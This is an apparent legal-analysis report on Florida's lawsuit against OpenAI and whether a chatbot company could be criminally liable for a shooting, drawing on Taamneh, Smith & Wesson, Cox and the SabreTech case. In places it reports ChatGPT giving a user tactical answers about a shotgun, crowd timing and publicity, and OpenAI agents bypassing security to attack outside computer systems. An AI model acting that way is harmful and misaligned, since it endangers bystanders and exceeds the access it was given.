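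If the state can prove this, it will have shown that a named executive heard a warning and went ahead anyway, which is close to textbook recklessness. But it would still have to show what the extra weeks of testing would have caught. Florida also hasn't linked GPT-4o to the FSU shooting. It lists five people who used the model "to devastating effect," including the alleged shooter in British Columbia and a 16-year-old who died by suicide, but not Ikner. If he used a different model, the rushed launch of GPT-4o has little to do with the case Uthmeier talks about most.

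Other allegations concern Altman's honesty. In December 2022 he allegedly assured OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, but when the board asked for proof, it learned that some had not been approved. In 2023 he allegedly said that the company's lawyers thought a new model needed no safety review. The general counsel wrote that he was "confused where sam got that impression." The board fired Altman that November for not being candid with it, and he returned within four days. These episodes could help prove that he knew of safety procedures and avoided them, but they don't show that he knew ChatGPT was helping people plan killings.

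Florida also emphasizes OpenAI's treatment of its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than today's. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power, allegedly gave it 1% to 2%, and then dissolved it. The team's head, Jan Leike, told the board that safety was "coming third," behind products and research. This is good evidence of the company's priorities. But the team worked on the danger that a future AI might turn on humanity, and more computing power for that work probably would not have changed what ChatGPT told a student about a shotgun.

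Waagmeester (2026) noted in *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* that the 83-page filing presents the story of ChatGPT's management alongside tragedies in which people had used it. The arrangement is effective, but the state still has to connect the two. The filing does not allege that anyone at OpenAI saw Ikner's messages before the shooting. Strangely, it also gives the British Columbia case only a line or two and omits the report that OpenAI's staff had considered calling the police.

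Much of the complaint's account of Altman comes from an April 2026 *New Yorker* article, and other parts come from news reports and earlier lawsuits. This is normal, because a complaint only has to set out what the plaintiff intends to prove. At trial, though, Florida would need testimony from the employees or the documents they wrote. It can seek both through discovery, the stage of a civil suit when each side can demand records and question witnesses under oath. The state could get the internal emails missing from the prosecutors' published subpoena list through discovery first.

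### The detour through federal court

OpenAI first moved the case from state court in Highlands County to federal court. A defendant can "remove" a civil suit this way if the plaintiff could have filed it in federal court, often because the suit depends on federal law. According to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026), OpenAI cited the state's use of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that requires many online services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from children under 13.

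Florida had tried to keep the case out of federal court. In the complaint, the state wrote that it asserts no federal claims, and count IV treats a breach of COPPA as an unfair practice under Florida law. On 10 July the state asked Judge Cannon to return the case to state court and to make OpenAI pay the legal costs of the move to federal court. The state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the litigation, as Mealey's reported in *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

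The state had good reason to avoid suing under COPPA itself. Uthmeier's predecessor, Ashley Moody, brought a COPPA claim against Meta, and a federal judge ruled that her chosen Florida court had no jurisdiction over it because such suits generally belong where the defendant is located (Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*). OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so if Florida had included a COPPA claim, it might have had to try its case in California.

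Cannon sent the suit back to state court in September 2026. News of her order came out on 10 September, two days after Uthmeier's press conference in Tampa. According to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), she held that the federal court lacked jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law, and that complete preemption did not apply.

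The first holding is typical. A state-law claim can belong in federal court if it necessarily raises a federal issue that is disputed and substantial, and if a federal court can hear it without upsetting the division of work between state and federal courts, but few claims pass this test. Duane Morris' *New York State Court of Mind* (2025) describes a similar case, in which New York sued over a data breach and also alleged violations of federal law. The defendants removed that case too, and a magistrate judge concluded that it did not meet the test. OpenAI's argument had some basis, because Florida cannot win count IV without showing that OpenAI broke COPPA, but the other nine counts do not depend on COPPA.

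Complete preemption is a rule about which court hears a case. In a few areas, Congress has replaced state law so thoroughly that courts treat a claim as federal even if the plaintiff mentions only state law. For example, if a worker sues under state law for benefits owed by an employer's pension plan, the claim usually counts as federal, and the employer can move the case to federal court. Cannon found that Florida's claims were not of this kind.

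Ordinary preemption is a defense in which the defendant argues that a claim should fail because a federal law overrides the state law. Either a state or a federal judge can decide it, so Cannon's order leaves open whether any federal law blocks Florida's claims. OpenAI can still raise preemption in Highlands County, along with Section 230, the federal liability shield for online services. Florida won its choice of court, after a delay of about three months.

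### The September motion

Florida asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, after the case had returned to Highlands County. The injunction would bind OpenAI until the trial. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails and to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. The order would also cover data from children under 13 and claims about ChatGPT's safety and accuracy. The state also objects to the chatbot's use of the first person and wants OpenAI to stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

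Uthmeier says OpenAI has admitted that it cannot regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). The state's lawyers wrote that the defendants had publicly endorsed the kind of order the state is seeking: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But a company can want the government to slow down every AI developer without wanting a court to slow it down alone.

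The motion also goes well beyond the June complaint, which did not seek a halt to new models or an outright ban on minors. The complaint's closest allegation is that offering ChatGPT without adequate safety testing is an unfair practice. To support the new request, Florida cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into or attacked other organizations' computers. The targets included Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Australian government health statistics portal. These serious incidents bear on whether OpenAI can control its next model, but much less on whether it misled Florida families about a chatbot.

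A plaintiff seeking a temporary injunction generally has to show that it will probably win, that waiting for trial would cause harm money can't repair, and that the order would serve the public interest. Florida's case looks strongest on the narrower requests. A judge can tell fairly easily whether OpenAI is collecting data from ten-year-olds without asking their parents. The request about new models is much harder to grant, because a county court would have to decide whose guardrails were independent and good enough for software that OpenAI develops in California and offers worldwide.

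Uthmeier lost a similar motion in August 2025, when federal judge Mark Walker denied him a temporary injunction against Snap, the company behind Snapchat (Bloomberg Government, *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*, 2025). Walker thought Florida was unlikely to win because its law keeping children off certain social media was probably unconstitutional. The OpenAI motion relies on a general consumer statute instead, and a state judge will decide it. But an order keeping every minor in Florida off ChatGPT would invite a similar free-speech objection. The motion was pending at the end of September 2026.

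### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's public reply to the suit has been conciliatory. In June a spokesperson told PYMNTS that minors "need significant protection" and that the company was committed to getting this right. OpenAI has also pointed to a tool that predicts a user's age and others that help parents monitor their children's use, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Florida had already argued in its complaint that the parental controls apply to a child's account only if someone links it to a parent's.

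OpenAI's lawyers have taken a harder line in the private suits over the FSU shooting, arguing in October 2026 that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, Law360 reported. Strict liability of the kind Florida pleads applies to products, so counts VII and VIII would fail if the Highlands County court accepted the same argument. The consumer protection counts would survive because the statute covers services as well as goods.

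### What a criminal law would add

The civil suit is much easier to win than a prosecution would be. Florida generally has to show only that its claims are more likely true than not, whereas prosecutors must prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. The state can also collect civil penalties if OpenAI should have known its conduct was wrong, while Florida's current criminal rule on principals requires intent. The state alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" murders, but none of the ten counts requires it to prove that.

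Most of the penalties Uthmeier proposed in Tampa have a civil counterpart. Fines resemble the $10,000 penalties, and if those are too small to affect a company of OpenAI's size, the Legislature could raise them without creating a crime. Payments to victims resemble the damages that victims' families are already seeking in their own suits. An outside monitor would serve much the same purpose as the independent guardrails in the September motion. Suspension has a partial equivalent, since barring minors from ChatGPT would end part of OpenAI's business in the state.

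The civil suit cannot produce a conviction. A company can settle a consumer case without admitting anything and call the payment a cost of doing business, but a finding that it took part in a murder is much harder to explain away. That stigma is probably the main thing a criminal law would add, and it may deter companies more than a fine would. It is also a reason to be careful about what mental state the law requires. Under a "should have known" standard, like the one in HB 1159, a company would be convicted for the same carelessness that now brings a civil penalty, and the only difference would be the higher burden of proof.

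A better argument for a new law is that consumer protection law doesn't fit the shooting well. The statute protects people who buy or use a product from the business that supplies it. Someone else who used ChatGPT killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba, and whether OpenAI had misled that user about the chatbot's reliability seems irrelevant. Florida's negligence and nuisance claims do cover harm to bystanders, but the state must still persuade a court that OpenAI owed those bystanders a duty and that its carelessness caused their deaths. A criminal statute could address the wrong directly by defining what help a company's chatbot must not give.

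A state prosecution would also keep OpenAI in state court. The removal rule the company used this summer covers civil suits, and a defendant can move a state prosecution to federal court only in a few situations, such as when the defendant is a federal officer.

However, pursuing civil and criminal cases at once may limit what Florida learns from Altman and other OpenAI employees about what the company knew. They can refuse to answer questions in the civil suit if their answers might incriminate them, and they may be more likely to do so if they take the threat of prosecution seriously.

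## When supplying a service counts as aiding a crime: Twitter v. Taamneh

Florida's criminal theory is that OpenAI aided a murder. Courts have long had to distinguish accomplices from businesses that merely sold something to a criminal, and the leading recent case about online services is the Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The case interprets a federal civil statute, so it does not bind Florida courts in criminal cases. But OpenAI's lawyers would surely cite it, and Florida's own test for an accomplice is at least as hard to meet.

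### The nightclub attack

In 2017 Abdulkadir Masharipov attacked the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of the Islamic State (ISIS) and killed 39 people, including Nawras Alassaf. Alassaf's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, which owns YouTube. They relied on a 2016 statute that lets American victims of international terrorism claim damages from anyone who aids and abets an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance."

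The family said that for years the companies had knowingly let ISIS recruit, raise money and spread propaganda on their platforms, and had removed too little ISIS material. They also blamed the recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user sees, for steering that material to people likely to be interested in it. They did not claim that the companies wanted the attack to happen. A federal appeals court let the suit go ahead, but on 18 May 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it.

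Justice Clarence Thomas took his framework from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a woman who kept the accounts for her partner's burglary business. He killed a man during a break-in, and the court held her liable for the death. Under *Halberstam*, a plaintiff must prove three things:

- the person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury;
- the defendant was generally aware of playing a part in something illegal;
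- the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrongful act.

The Court accepted that the family had alleged the first two, but their case failed on the third. To judge whether help is substantial, courts look at six factors: the nature of the wrongful act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. Thomas warned against treating these as a checklist. The central question is whether the defendant consciously and culpably took part in the wrong in order to help it succeed. A plaintiff with weak evidence of knowledge needs stronger evidence of assistance, and vice versa.

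The Court set a demanding standard because "helping" has no natural limit. A mail carrier who delivers a robber's letters has helped the robber. If a company became an accomplice just by knowing that criminals used its service and failing to stop them, every phone company and email provider would qualify. The family's theory would also have made the platforms liable for every ISIS attack, since it did not rely on any facts specific to the Reina nightclub attack. The family did not allege that Masharipov or ISIS had used the platforms to plan that attack.

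### Neutral algorithms and failure to act

The Court treated the recommendation algorithms as part of the platforms' infrastructure. The algorithms matched any content, whether from ISIS or a cooking channel, with any user likely to watch it. Once the software was running, Thomas wrote, the companies "at most allegedly stood back and watched."

The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms "Passive Nonfeasance"?* criticizes this part of the opinion, and the criticism has some merit. A company that builds a system to choose what people watch has done more than fail to prevent misuse of its service. But the family would probably have lost even if the Court had called the algorithms active, because the family would still have had to show that the companies meant to help with the attack.

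The family's remaining complaint was that the companies had done too little. A failure to act, which courts call "nonfeasance", rarely makes anyone an accomplice, because the law imposes no "generalized duty to rescue," as Thomas wrote in the Court's opinion (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023). It can be culpable if the defendant had an independent duty to act, but the family could not identify a duty to cut off customers who used the platforms for crime. The Court added that even with such a duty, the companies' inaction would have been too distant from this attack to count as substantial help.

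Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the opinion but called it "narrow in important respects" and wrote that different allegations might lead to different conclusions, according to Howe's *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content* (2023). But Brookings' *The long reach of Taamneh* points out that the Court's analysis rests on general tort law, so it will influence cases unrelated to terrorism.

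### Gun makers and an internet provider

The Supreme Court returned to the subject on 5 June 2025 in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Mexico had sued seven American gun makers over weapons that reached drug cartels. A federal statute bars most suits over the criminal misuse of guns, with an exception for companies that knowingly broke a gun law themselves. Mexico argued that the makers had done so by aiding and abetting dealers who sold guns illegally to traffickers.

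This was also a civil suit, but the Court had to apply the federal *criminal* law of aiding and abetting to decide it, so it is a better guide than *Taamneh* to how judges might treat a prosecution. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous Court that an accomplice must take some affirmative step to further the crime and intend to help bring it about. She drew three other principles from earlier cases: aiding usually concerns a specific crime, it usually requires an act, and ordinary business that occasionally helps a criminal is unlikely to count, even if the seller knows that some customers will misuse the goods.

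All of them counted against Mexico's case. The Court had "little doubt" that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the gun makers knew it. But Mexico could not identify those dealers or show that the makers knew who they were, and the makers sold to everyone on the same terms through independent distributors.

Kagan contrasted this with *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that had supplied morphine to a small-town doctor. An average physician needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The pharmacy sold this doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which is at least 300 times as much morphine as an average physician needed. It offered him special discounts and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. A company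 can therefore be guilty of helping a customer commit a crime, but this pharmacy knew who its customer was and worked to sell him more.

Uthmeier's predecessor as Florida attorney general, Ashley Moody, joined other state attorneys general in a brief urging the Court to rule for the gun makers in *Smith & Wesson*. OpenAI's lawyers may point this out, though the state's positions are not strictly inconsistent, since Congress had passed a statute specifically to protect gun makers.

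The third case, the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), concerned music piracy. Cox provides internet service to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, it received 163,148 notices linking particular connections to illegal copying. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for piracy in that time, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded Sony and other copyright owners $1 billion.

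On 25 March 2026 the Court reversed. Thomas wrote that a service provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended the service to be used that way, and that knowing customers will break the law is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged the infringement or sold a service with no substantial lawful use.

Thomas relied on copyright precedents, while Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, applied *Taamneh*. She agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the majority had defined intent too narrowly. She wrote that under the common law, a court can sometimes infer intent from what a defendant knew. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, could be liable for aiding the shooting even without wanting it to happen. But Cox knew only which connection the pirates had used,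 and a household or a whole college dormitory might share one.

Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, expects lawyers to cite *Cox* in future disputes about AI that goes wrong without anyone having "intentionally" designed it to. OpenAI would do well under the majority's approach because ChatGPT clearly has substantial lawful uses. Even most of Ikner's own messages were about things like homework and haircuts. Sotomayor's approach is more promising for Uthmeier, but only two justices support it, and it still requires knowledge of a particular wrongdoer.

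### Florida's test for a principal

A Florida prosecutor who charged OpenAI with aiding the murders would have to prove that the company consciously intended the crime to be committed and that it did or said something that was meant to help and did help. These requirements come from the state's standard jury instruction on principals, which Forms Workflow's *3.5(a) Principals* reproduces.

The instruction therefore requires that a defendant both want the crime to happen and act in order to help it happen. A man who hopes someone will rob his neighbor, and who innocently tells a passing burglar the time, meets only the first requirement.

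*Principal Theory*, a guide on a Tampa criminal-defense site, quotes *Hanks v. State* (2010), in which a Florida appeals court held that a judge errs by giving the instruction without evidence of both conscious intent and an act or word meant to help. Three years later, the court in *Orinthid Jabbar Hayes, v. State of Florida* considered what it called a novel challenge to the instruction and found no error. A prosecutor who wanted a looser test would probably need the Legislature to change the law.

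### The Florida State University facts

The first element, a crime by someone else, should be the easiest to prove. Ikner has pleaded not guilty, but he allegedly opened fire in front of many witnesses.

The second is that OpenAI did an act or said a word. Prosecutors would say ChatGPT's words were OpenAI's because the company trained the model, ran it and sent the answers. They could also point to the decision to release ChatGPT, which people certainly made. But that decision came long before the shooting and affected every user the same way, so it looks much more like selling a gun than helping a particular gunman.

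The words must also have helped. The answer about the student union is the best evidence that they did. ChatGPT told Ikner that the building was busiest around lunchtime, and the shooting there began shortly before noon. He was a student there and may well have known this already, but the instruction's wording does not require that the crime would have failed without the help. The answer about the shotgun's safety catch is weaker evidence because the shotgun never fired.

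Prosecutors could also argue that ChatGPT encouraged him when it told him that a shooting with a certain number of victims would almost certainly get national coverage. If he wanted publicity, he could learn from that answer how to get it. A jury might instead see the answer as a plain prediction that any journalist could have made. "Advise", which is also in the instruction, fits the exchange better than "encourage".

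The last two elements are that OpenAI meant the words to help with the crime and consciously intended the crime to happen. There is almost no public evidence of either. OpenAI meant ChatGPT to be useful to its users in general, which doesn't amount to wanting to help a killer. With hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI could be almost sure that some would plan violence, but the gun makers were in much the same position, and the Court ruled for them.

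Prosecutors might follow Sotomayor's approach and argue that anyone who read Ikner's messages that morning would have known what was coming. As far as the public evidence shows, no one at OpenAI read them. Whether a company can know something that none of its employees knew is a separate, hard question. Unless the subpoenas turned up much stronger evidence, a judge following *Hanks* should refuse to give the jury the principals instruction, which would end the aiding case.

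The British Columbia shooting comes closer, because staff there reportedly knew about a particular user and discussed calling the police. But OpenAI had banned the account, whereas the pharmacy in *Direct Sales* offered its customer discounts. In the British Columbia case, people blame OpenAI mainly for staying silent, which is nonfeasance.

Aiding law has another gap when no human commits the crime. The Independent Florida Alligator's *Who's responsible when AI goes rogue* (2026) discusses OpenAI agents that bypassed security on US government websites and hacked an Australian health database. If nobody told the agents to do this, OpenAI could not have aided another person's crime. A law that only extended accomplice liability to chatbot companies would not cover such cases.

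### Is a chatbot like a social media platform?

The six factors from *Halberstam* are a civil test, but they are a convenient way to compare what ChatGPT did with what the platforms did.

| Factor | The platforms and the nightclub attack | ChatGPT and the campus shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act | Terrorist mass murder | Mass shooting |
| Amount of help | Hosting and recommending ISIS material, with no alleged use in planning the attack | Answers about guns, crowds and publicity |
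| Presence | None | None, though the last message came about three minutes before the shooting |
| Relationship | The same distant one they had with billions of users | An ordinary account, but with answers composed for its user |
| State of mind | Knew that ISIS used the platforms | Knew that some users might seek help with crimes; no public sign that anyone knew of Ikner |
| Duration | Several years of general service to ISIS | About two and a half hours that morning, after more than a year of other conversations |

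Florida has a much better case than Alassaf's family on the amount of help. The platforms passed along what other people had written, while ChatGPT composed its own answers to Ikner's questions and offered to adapt its shotgun instructions to his model of gun. The Court rejected the claims against the platforms partly because the plaintiffs had not alleged that they "advised" ISIS. ChatGPT did advise Ikner, in the everyday sense of the word, on the morning of the attack, and it is hard to call that nonfeasance.

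However, ChatGPT composes answers for everyone, so composing one for a particular person is not special treatment. The law firm Freshfields notes that *Taamneh* left room for liability when a business provides a routine service "in an unusual way," and that the Court's only example was *Direct Sales*. Nothing reported so far suggests that OpenAI served Ikner unusually. He got the same software as a student asking about the French Revolution, and it took about as little account of his purpose as Twitter's algorithms did of a video's content.

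The complaint that OpenAI should have warned the police is weaker still, because it concerns only a failure to act. Law360 reported two defenses from one of the private suits, lack of knowledge and no duty to warn, and both closely match the reasoning in *Taamneh*. The chatbot's answers are therefore a better basis for a prosecution than OpenAI's failure to warn the police, though Uthmeier has complained about both.

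Comparing ChatGPT to the platforms in Taamneh could also weaken a First Amendment defense for OpenAI. Brookings reports that Texas used the Court's description of platforms as "passive" to argue that social media companies have no First Amendment interest in their editorial policies. If OpenAI told one court that ChatGPT generates answers without regard to their content, Florida could quote that statement if the company told another court that the answers were protected speech.

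ChatGPT's help was more direct than the platforms' in Taamneh, but the evidence that OpenAI knew about the crime is similarly thin. In a civil case, a plaintiff could argue that the direct help makes up for the thin evidence of knowledge, and that might be enough. Under Florida's criminal jury instruction, however, the prosecution must prove conscious intent no matter how much the answers helped.

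If an OpenAI employee had typed the same answers to Ikner, prosecutors could have questioned that employee about what he or she suspected, and perhaps persuaded a jury that it amounted to intent. Because software wrote the answers, there may be no one to question. By automating the help, a company can remove the person whose intent would have made it a crime. Uthmeier's case for a new law is strongest on this point.

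### What the Legislature could change

None of the three Supreme Court decisions would stop Florida from writing a different rule. *Taamneh* interprets a terrorism statute, *Smith & Wesson* a gun statute and *Cox* the Copyright Act, and none of them holds that the Constitution requires an accomplice to have intended the crime. In her *Smith & Wesson* concurrence, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), Jackson faulted Mexico for asking courts to punish practices that legislatures had declined to prohibit. She wrote that Congress had left it to the political branches, "both state and federal," to decide the gun industry's duties. Uthmeier's September plan goes through the legislature, a route Mexico lacked.

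But the wording of a bill could bring the old rule back by accident. In *Taamneh* the Court reasoned that "aids and abets" is a familiar legal term, and that a legislature that uses it presumably means to keep its traditional limits. The same reasoning may apply to Uthmeier's preferred verb, "participate". Under Judge Learned Hand's classic 1938 definition, which Kagan quoted in 2025, an accomplice is someone who "participate[s] in" a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about." If Florida punished companies whose chatbots "participate" in crimes without defining the word, OpenAI could argue that the Legislature had adopted Hand's definition, including its intent requirement.

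The Legislature could avoid this by specifying the required mental state in the statute, and it could choose one lower than intent. Or it could drop the accomplice model and create the "independent duty to act" that Alassaf's family could not find, such as a duty to stop giving tactical help once a user has revealed a plan to hurt someone. The crime would then be the company's own breach of that duty, so prosecutors would have to show that the conversation had revealed the plan, but not that OpenAI wanted anyone to die. That would be hard to show in a case like Ikner's, because he never stated his plan outright in the published excerpts of his messages.

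## How a company can have criminal intent: the SabreTech prosecution

The biggest gap in Florida's case against OpenAI is intent. A company can have intent only if the law attributes a person's intent to it. Florida prosecutors have tried to prove a company's guilt for mass deaths before. In 1999 they charged an aircraft repair company, SabreTech, with 110 counts of murder and 110 of manslaughter over a plane crash. Federal prosecutors charged it separately, and a jury convicted it. Most of both cases had failed by the end of 2001, but the one federal conviction that survived is a useful guide to how a state might prove a chatbot company's fault.

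### The crash of ValuJet Flight 592

In January 1996 the airline ValuJet sent three used jets to SabreTech's hangar in Miami for an overhaul. Mechanics found that many of the oxygen generators on board were past their 12-year service life, according to *United States v. SabreTech, Inc.* (2001), an opinion of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The generators supply passengers' masks, and pulling on a mask releases a spring-loaded hammer, which starts a chemical reaction that produces oxygen and a great deal of heat. ValuJet warned in its work orders that unused generators could get extremely hot.

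A mechanic noticed that the generators had no shipping caps. He raised this with his supervisor, who told him to set the generators aside and keep working. The mechanics taped down the cords that trigger the hammers, labeled the generators "out-of-date" and boxed them up. Six weeks later a shipping clerk repacked them, and the boxes left the hangar with a ticket that read "Oxy Canisters Empty." On 11 May 1996 ValuJet staff put the boxes in the hold of Flight 592 to Atlanta. A fire broke out shortly after takeoff, and the plane crashed into the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board.

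Regulators had not required fire suppression in sealed holds like this one because they expected any fire to use up the oxygen and go out. But the generators made their own oxygen, according to EHS Today.

Knowledge of the danger was scattered among SabreTech's employees. The mechanics knew that the generators were old and had no caps. Old generators are not necessarily empty, but whoever filled in the ticket seems to have assumed that these were. Perhaps nobody understood that the company was putting live, uncapped generators on a passenger plane.

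### Murder charges that did not require intent

Florida charged SabreTech on 13 July 1999 with 220 homicide counts and one count of illegally transporting hazardous waste, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Contractor Charged in Death of 110 on Valujet* (1999). The state apparently charged none of the company's executives or employees, according to AVweb's *Criminal Liability in Aviation*.

Time reported that prosecutors based the murder and manslaughter charges on the waste count, which alleged unlawful transport. In Florida, third-degree murder is an unintended killing by someone who is committing certain felonies, so the state had to prove the felony and connect it to the deaths, but did not have to show that anyone at SabreTech wanted the passengers to die. Florida's manslaughter law also covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence", which is closer to recklessness than to ordinary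 carelessness.

This theory avoids the main weakness in treating OpenAI as a principal. SabreTech was not accused of helping anyone else commit a crime, so it didn't matter whether it wanted one to happen. But a third-degree murder case against OpenAI would need a felony that the company itself committed, and Uthmeier has not publicly identified one. SabreTech had to follow federal rules on packing oxygen generators, while OpenAI had no comparable rule on what ChatGPT must not say to a user like Ikner. Causation would also be harder to prove, because a gunman chose to shoot people at Florida State, whereas nobody chose to start the fire on Flight 592.

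It was also uncertain whether a Florida company could commit murder. The Florida Supreme Court remarked in *State Ex Rel. Losey v. Willard*, a 1951 gambling case, that companies are generally immune from prosecution for crimes of personal violence, though it noted that at least one court elsewhere had allowed a manslaughter charge. The SabreTech prosecution could have tested that remark, but it ended in a plea bargain before any jury considered the murder counts.

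### The federal verdicts

The federal indictment named SabreTech and three employees, and 23 of its 24 counts were against the company. The trial took place in late 1999, and the jury's verdicts on the company depended heavily on the mental state each charge required.

| Charge against SabreTech | Mental element | Jury | Appeals court, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy and false maintenance records (5 counts) | Knowledge and willfulness | Not guilty | Not at issue |
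| Breaking the rules on packing and labeling hazardous material (8 counts) | Willfulness | Not guilty | Not at issue |
| Causing the generators to travel by air (8 counts) | Willfulness or recklessness | Guilty of recklessness | Convictions thrown out |
| Failing to train employees (1 count) | Willfulness | Guilty | Conviction upheld |
| Placing destructive devices on the plane (1 count) | Willfulness | Not guilty | Not at issue |

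The jury found the company guilty without finding any individual guilty. It acquitted the two employees who stood trial, and the third had skipped bail.

The eight recklessness convictions failed because prosecutors relied on rules issued under the wrong statute. Congress had made it a crime to recklessly break hazardous-material rules issued under federal aviation law. But after Congress passed a separate hazardous-materials statute in 1974, officials reissued the rules under that statute alone, which punished only willful violations. By 1996, none of the rules in the case could support a recklessness charge. Officials added an aviation statute to the legal basis for some of the rules in December 1996, seven months too late to apply to this case.

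The appeals court did not say that recklessness was too low a standard for a company, and it never considered whether the evidence of recklessness was strong enough. For Florida's drafters, the lesson is that the mental element has to be attached to a duty the company had at the time.

The court upheld the training conviction. SabreTech had a manual on handling hazardous material, so the jury could infer that the company knew the rules and knew it should teach them. Several employees testified that they had received no such training. The court thought this evidence was enough to prove willfulness, although it also wrote that the repair station's personnel "committed mistakes, but they did not commit crimes."

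This part of the case is the most useful to Uthmeier because the jury could find a company's guilty state of mind by comparing its manual with its conduct. His prosecutors have demanded the same kind of evidence from OpenAI, including its policies and training materials on violent threats. But the comparison worked against SabreTech because federal regulations required the training. If OpenAI ignored a policy it had adopted voluntarily, that might help prove recklessness but would not be a crime in itself.

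### How the state case ended

Five weeks after the federal appeal, SabreTech pleaded no contest in state court to a hazardous-materials charge. Prosecutors dropped all 220 murder and manslaughter counts in exchange, and SabreTech's parent company gave $250,000 each to an air-safety group and the United Way. Victims' relatives criticized the deal, according to the Associated Press's *Victims' relatives critical of airline repair company's plea bargain in ValuJet crash* (2001).

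The federal ruling probably made the plea more attractive to the state, although the state charges rested on different law. SabreTech had been out of business since 1999, and federal investigators had concluded that it shared responsibility for the crash with ValuJet and the Federal Aviation Administration, as CBS News reported in 2002. A federal judge resentenced the company that year on the training count to a $500,000 fine and three years' probation, according to *SabreTech Fined $500,000 in ValuJet Crash Resentencing* (2002).

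### Whose state of mind counts

American courts have several ways to attribute a state of mind to a company. The oldest is to treat an employee's state of mind as the company's. If an employee commits a crime on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, the company is guilty as well.

Florida's appeals courts accept a version of this rule. In the 1969 car dealership case, two salesmen allegedly got customers to sign a blank contract for a $1,150 Corvair and then filled in a price of $1,547. The state alleged that the dealership knowingly took the proceeds. Pearson reinstated the charges that a trial judge had dismissed, reasoning that this allegation, if proven, meant the dealership had acquiesced in the fraud.

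The Florida District Court of Appeal's *West Valley Estates, Inc. v. State* (1973) went further. A land company's vice-president, who ran its Florida operation, had told a contractor to dredge beyond the limits of a permit. The company's president and board knew nothing about it. The court upheld the company's conviction because the vice-president had authority over that part of the business. It added that a lower-ranking employee could also have made the company guilty if he had been acting within his authority.

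A stricter approach counts only the conduct of senior people. Under section 2.07 of the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, a company is generally guilty of a serious crime only if its board or a "high managerial agent" committed, authorized or recklessly tolerated it. Guam's statute on the *Criminal Liability of Corporations* has a similar rule and also covers a company's failure to perform a legal duty. Arizona uses the idea too, and *State v. Far W. Water & Sewer, Inc*, Past Paper Hero's summary of a 2010 case there, explains that a high managerial agent must have substantial discretion over important parts of the business, such as its safety policies.

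*West Valley* shows that Florida's courts do not require fault at that level, though proof of a senior manager's guilt would help a prosecutor. Florida's Legislature can also write its own rule. One regulatory statute, in Justia's *2008 Florida Code* (2008), counted any act or omission by an employee within the scope of the job as the company's "in every case."

The third approach pools what different employees know. Its leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeal from Massachusetts decided by the First Circuit. Banks had to report any cash withdrawal above $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing one teller several smaller checks at once, and the bank filed no reports until it received a grand jury subpoena. The jury acquitted the customer and two former head tellers but convicted the bank.

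The trial judge had told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew on the job. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The bank objected that this would turn poor internal communication into a crime. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their employees and should not escape liability by doing so.

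Pooling employees' knowledge established only what the bank knew, however, and the crime also required willfulness. The judge said jurors could find it if an employee had acted willfully or if the failure to report came from "flagrant organizational indifference." There was good evidence of both. A former teller testified that a head teller had once deliberately not reported the customer because he was "a good customer." The case may therefore be weaker support than it seems for convicting a company whose employees each knew only a harmless piece of the facts.

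No published Florida decision appears to have adopted pooled knowledge. A prosecutor could ask a Florida court to follow the Massachusetts case, but OpenAI would have a serious argument that *West Valley* requires an agent who committed the crime.

### Applying the rules to a chatbot

None of these approaches lets a court simply treat ChatGPT as the guilty employee, because a model is neither an employee nor a legal person. OpenAI does let it answer customers, so a prosecutor could argue that it has authority to speak for the company. But *West Valley* involved a man who knew the limits of a permit and decided to break them. Even if a court accepted software as an agent, the state would have to prove that the software had a guilty state of mind, and there is no established test for that.

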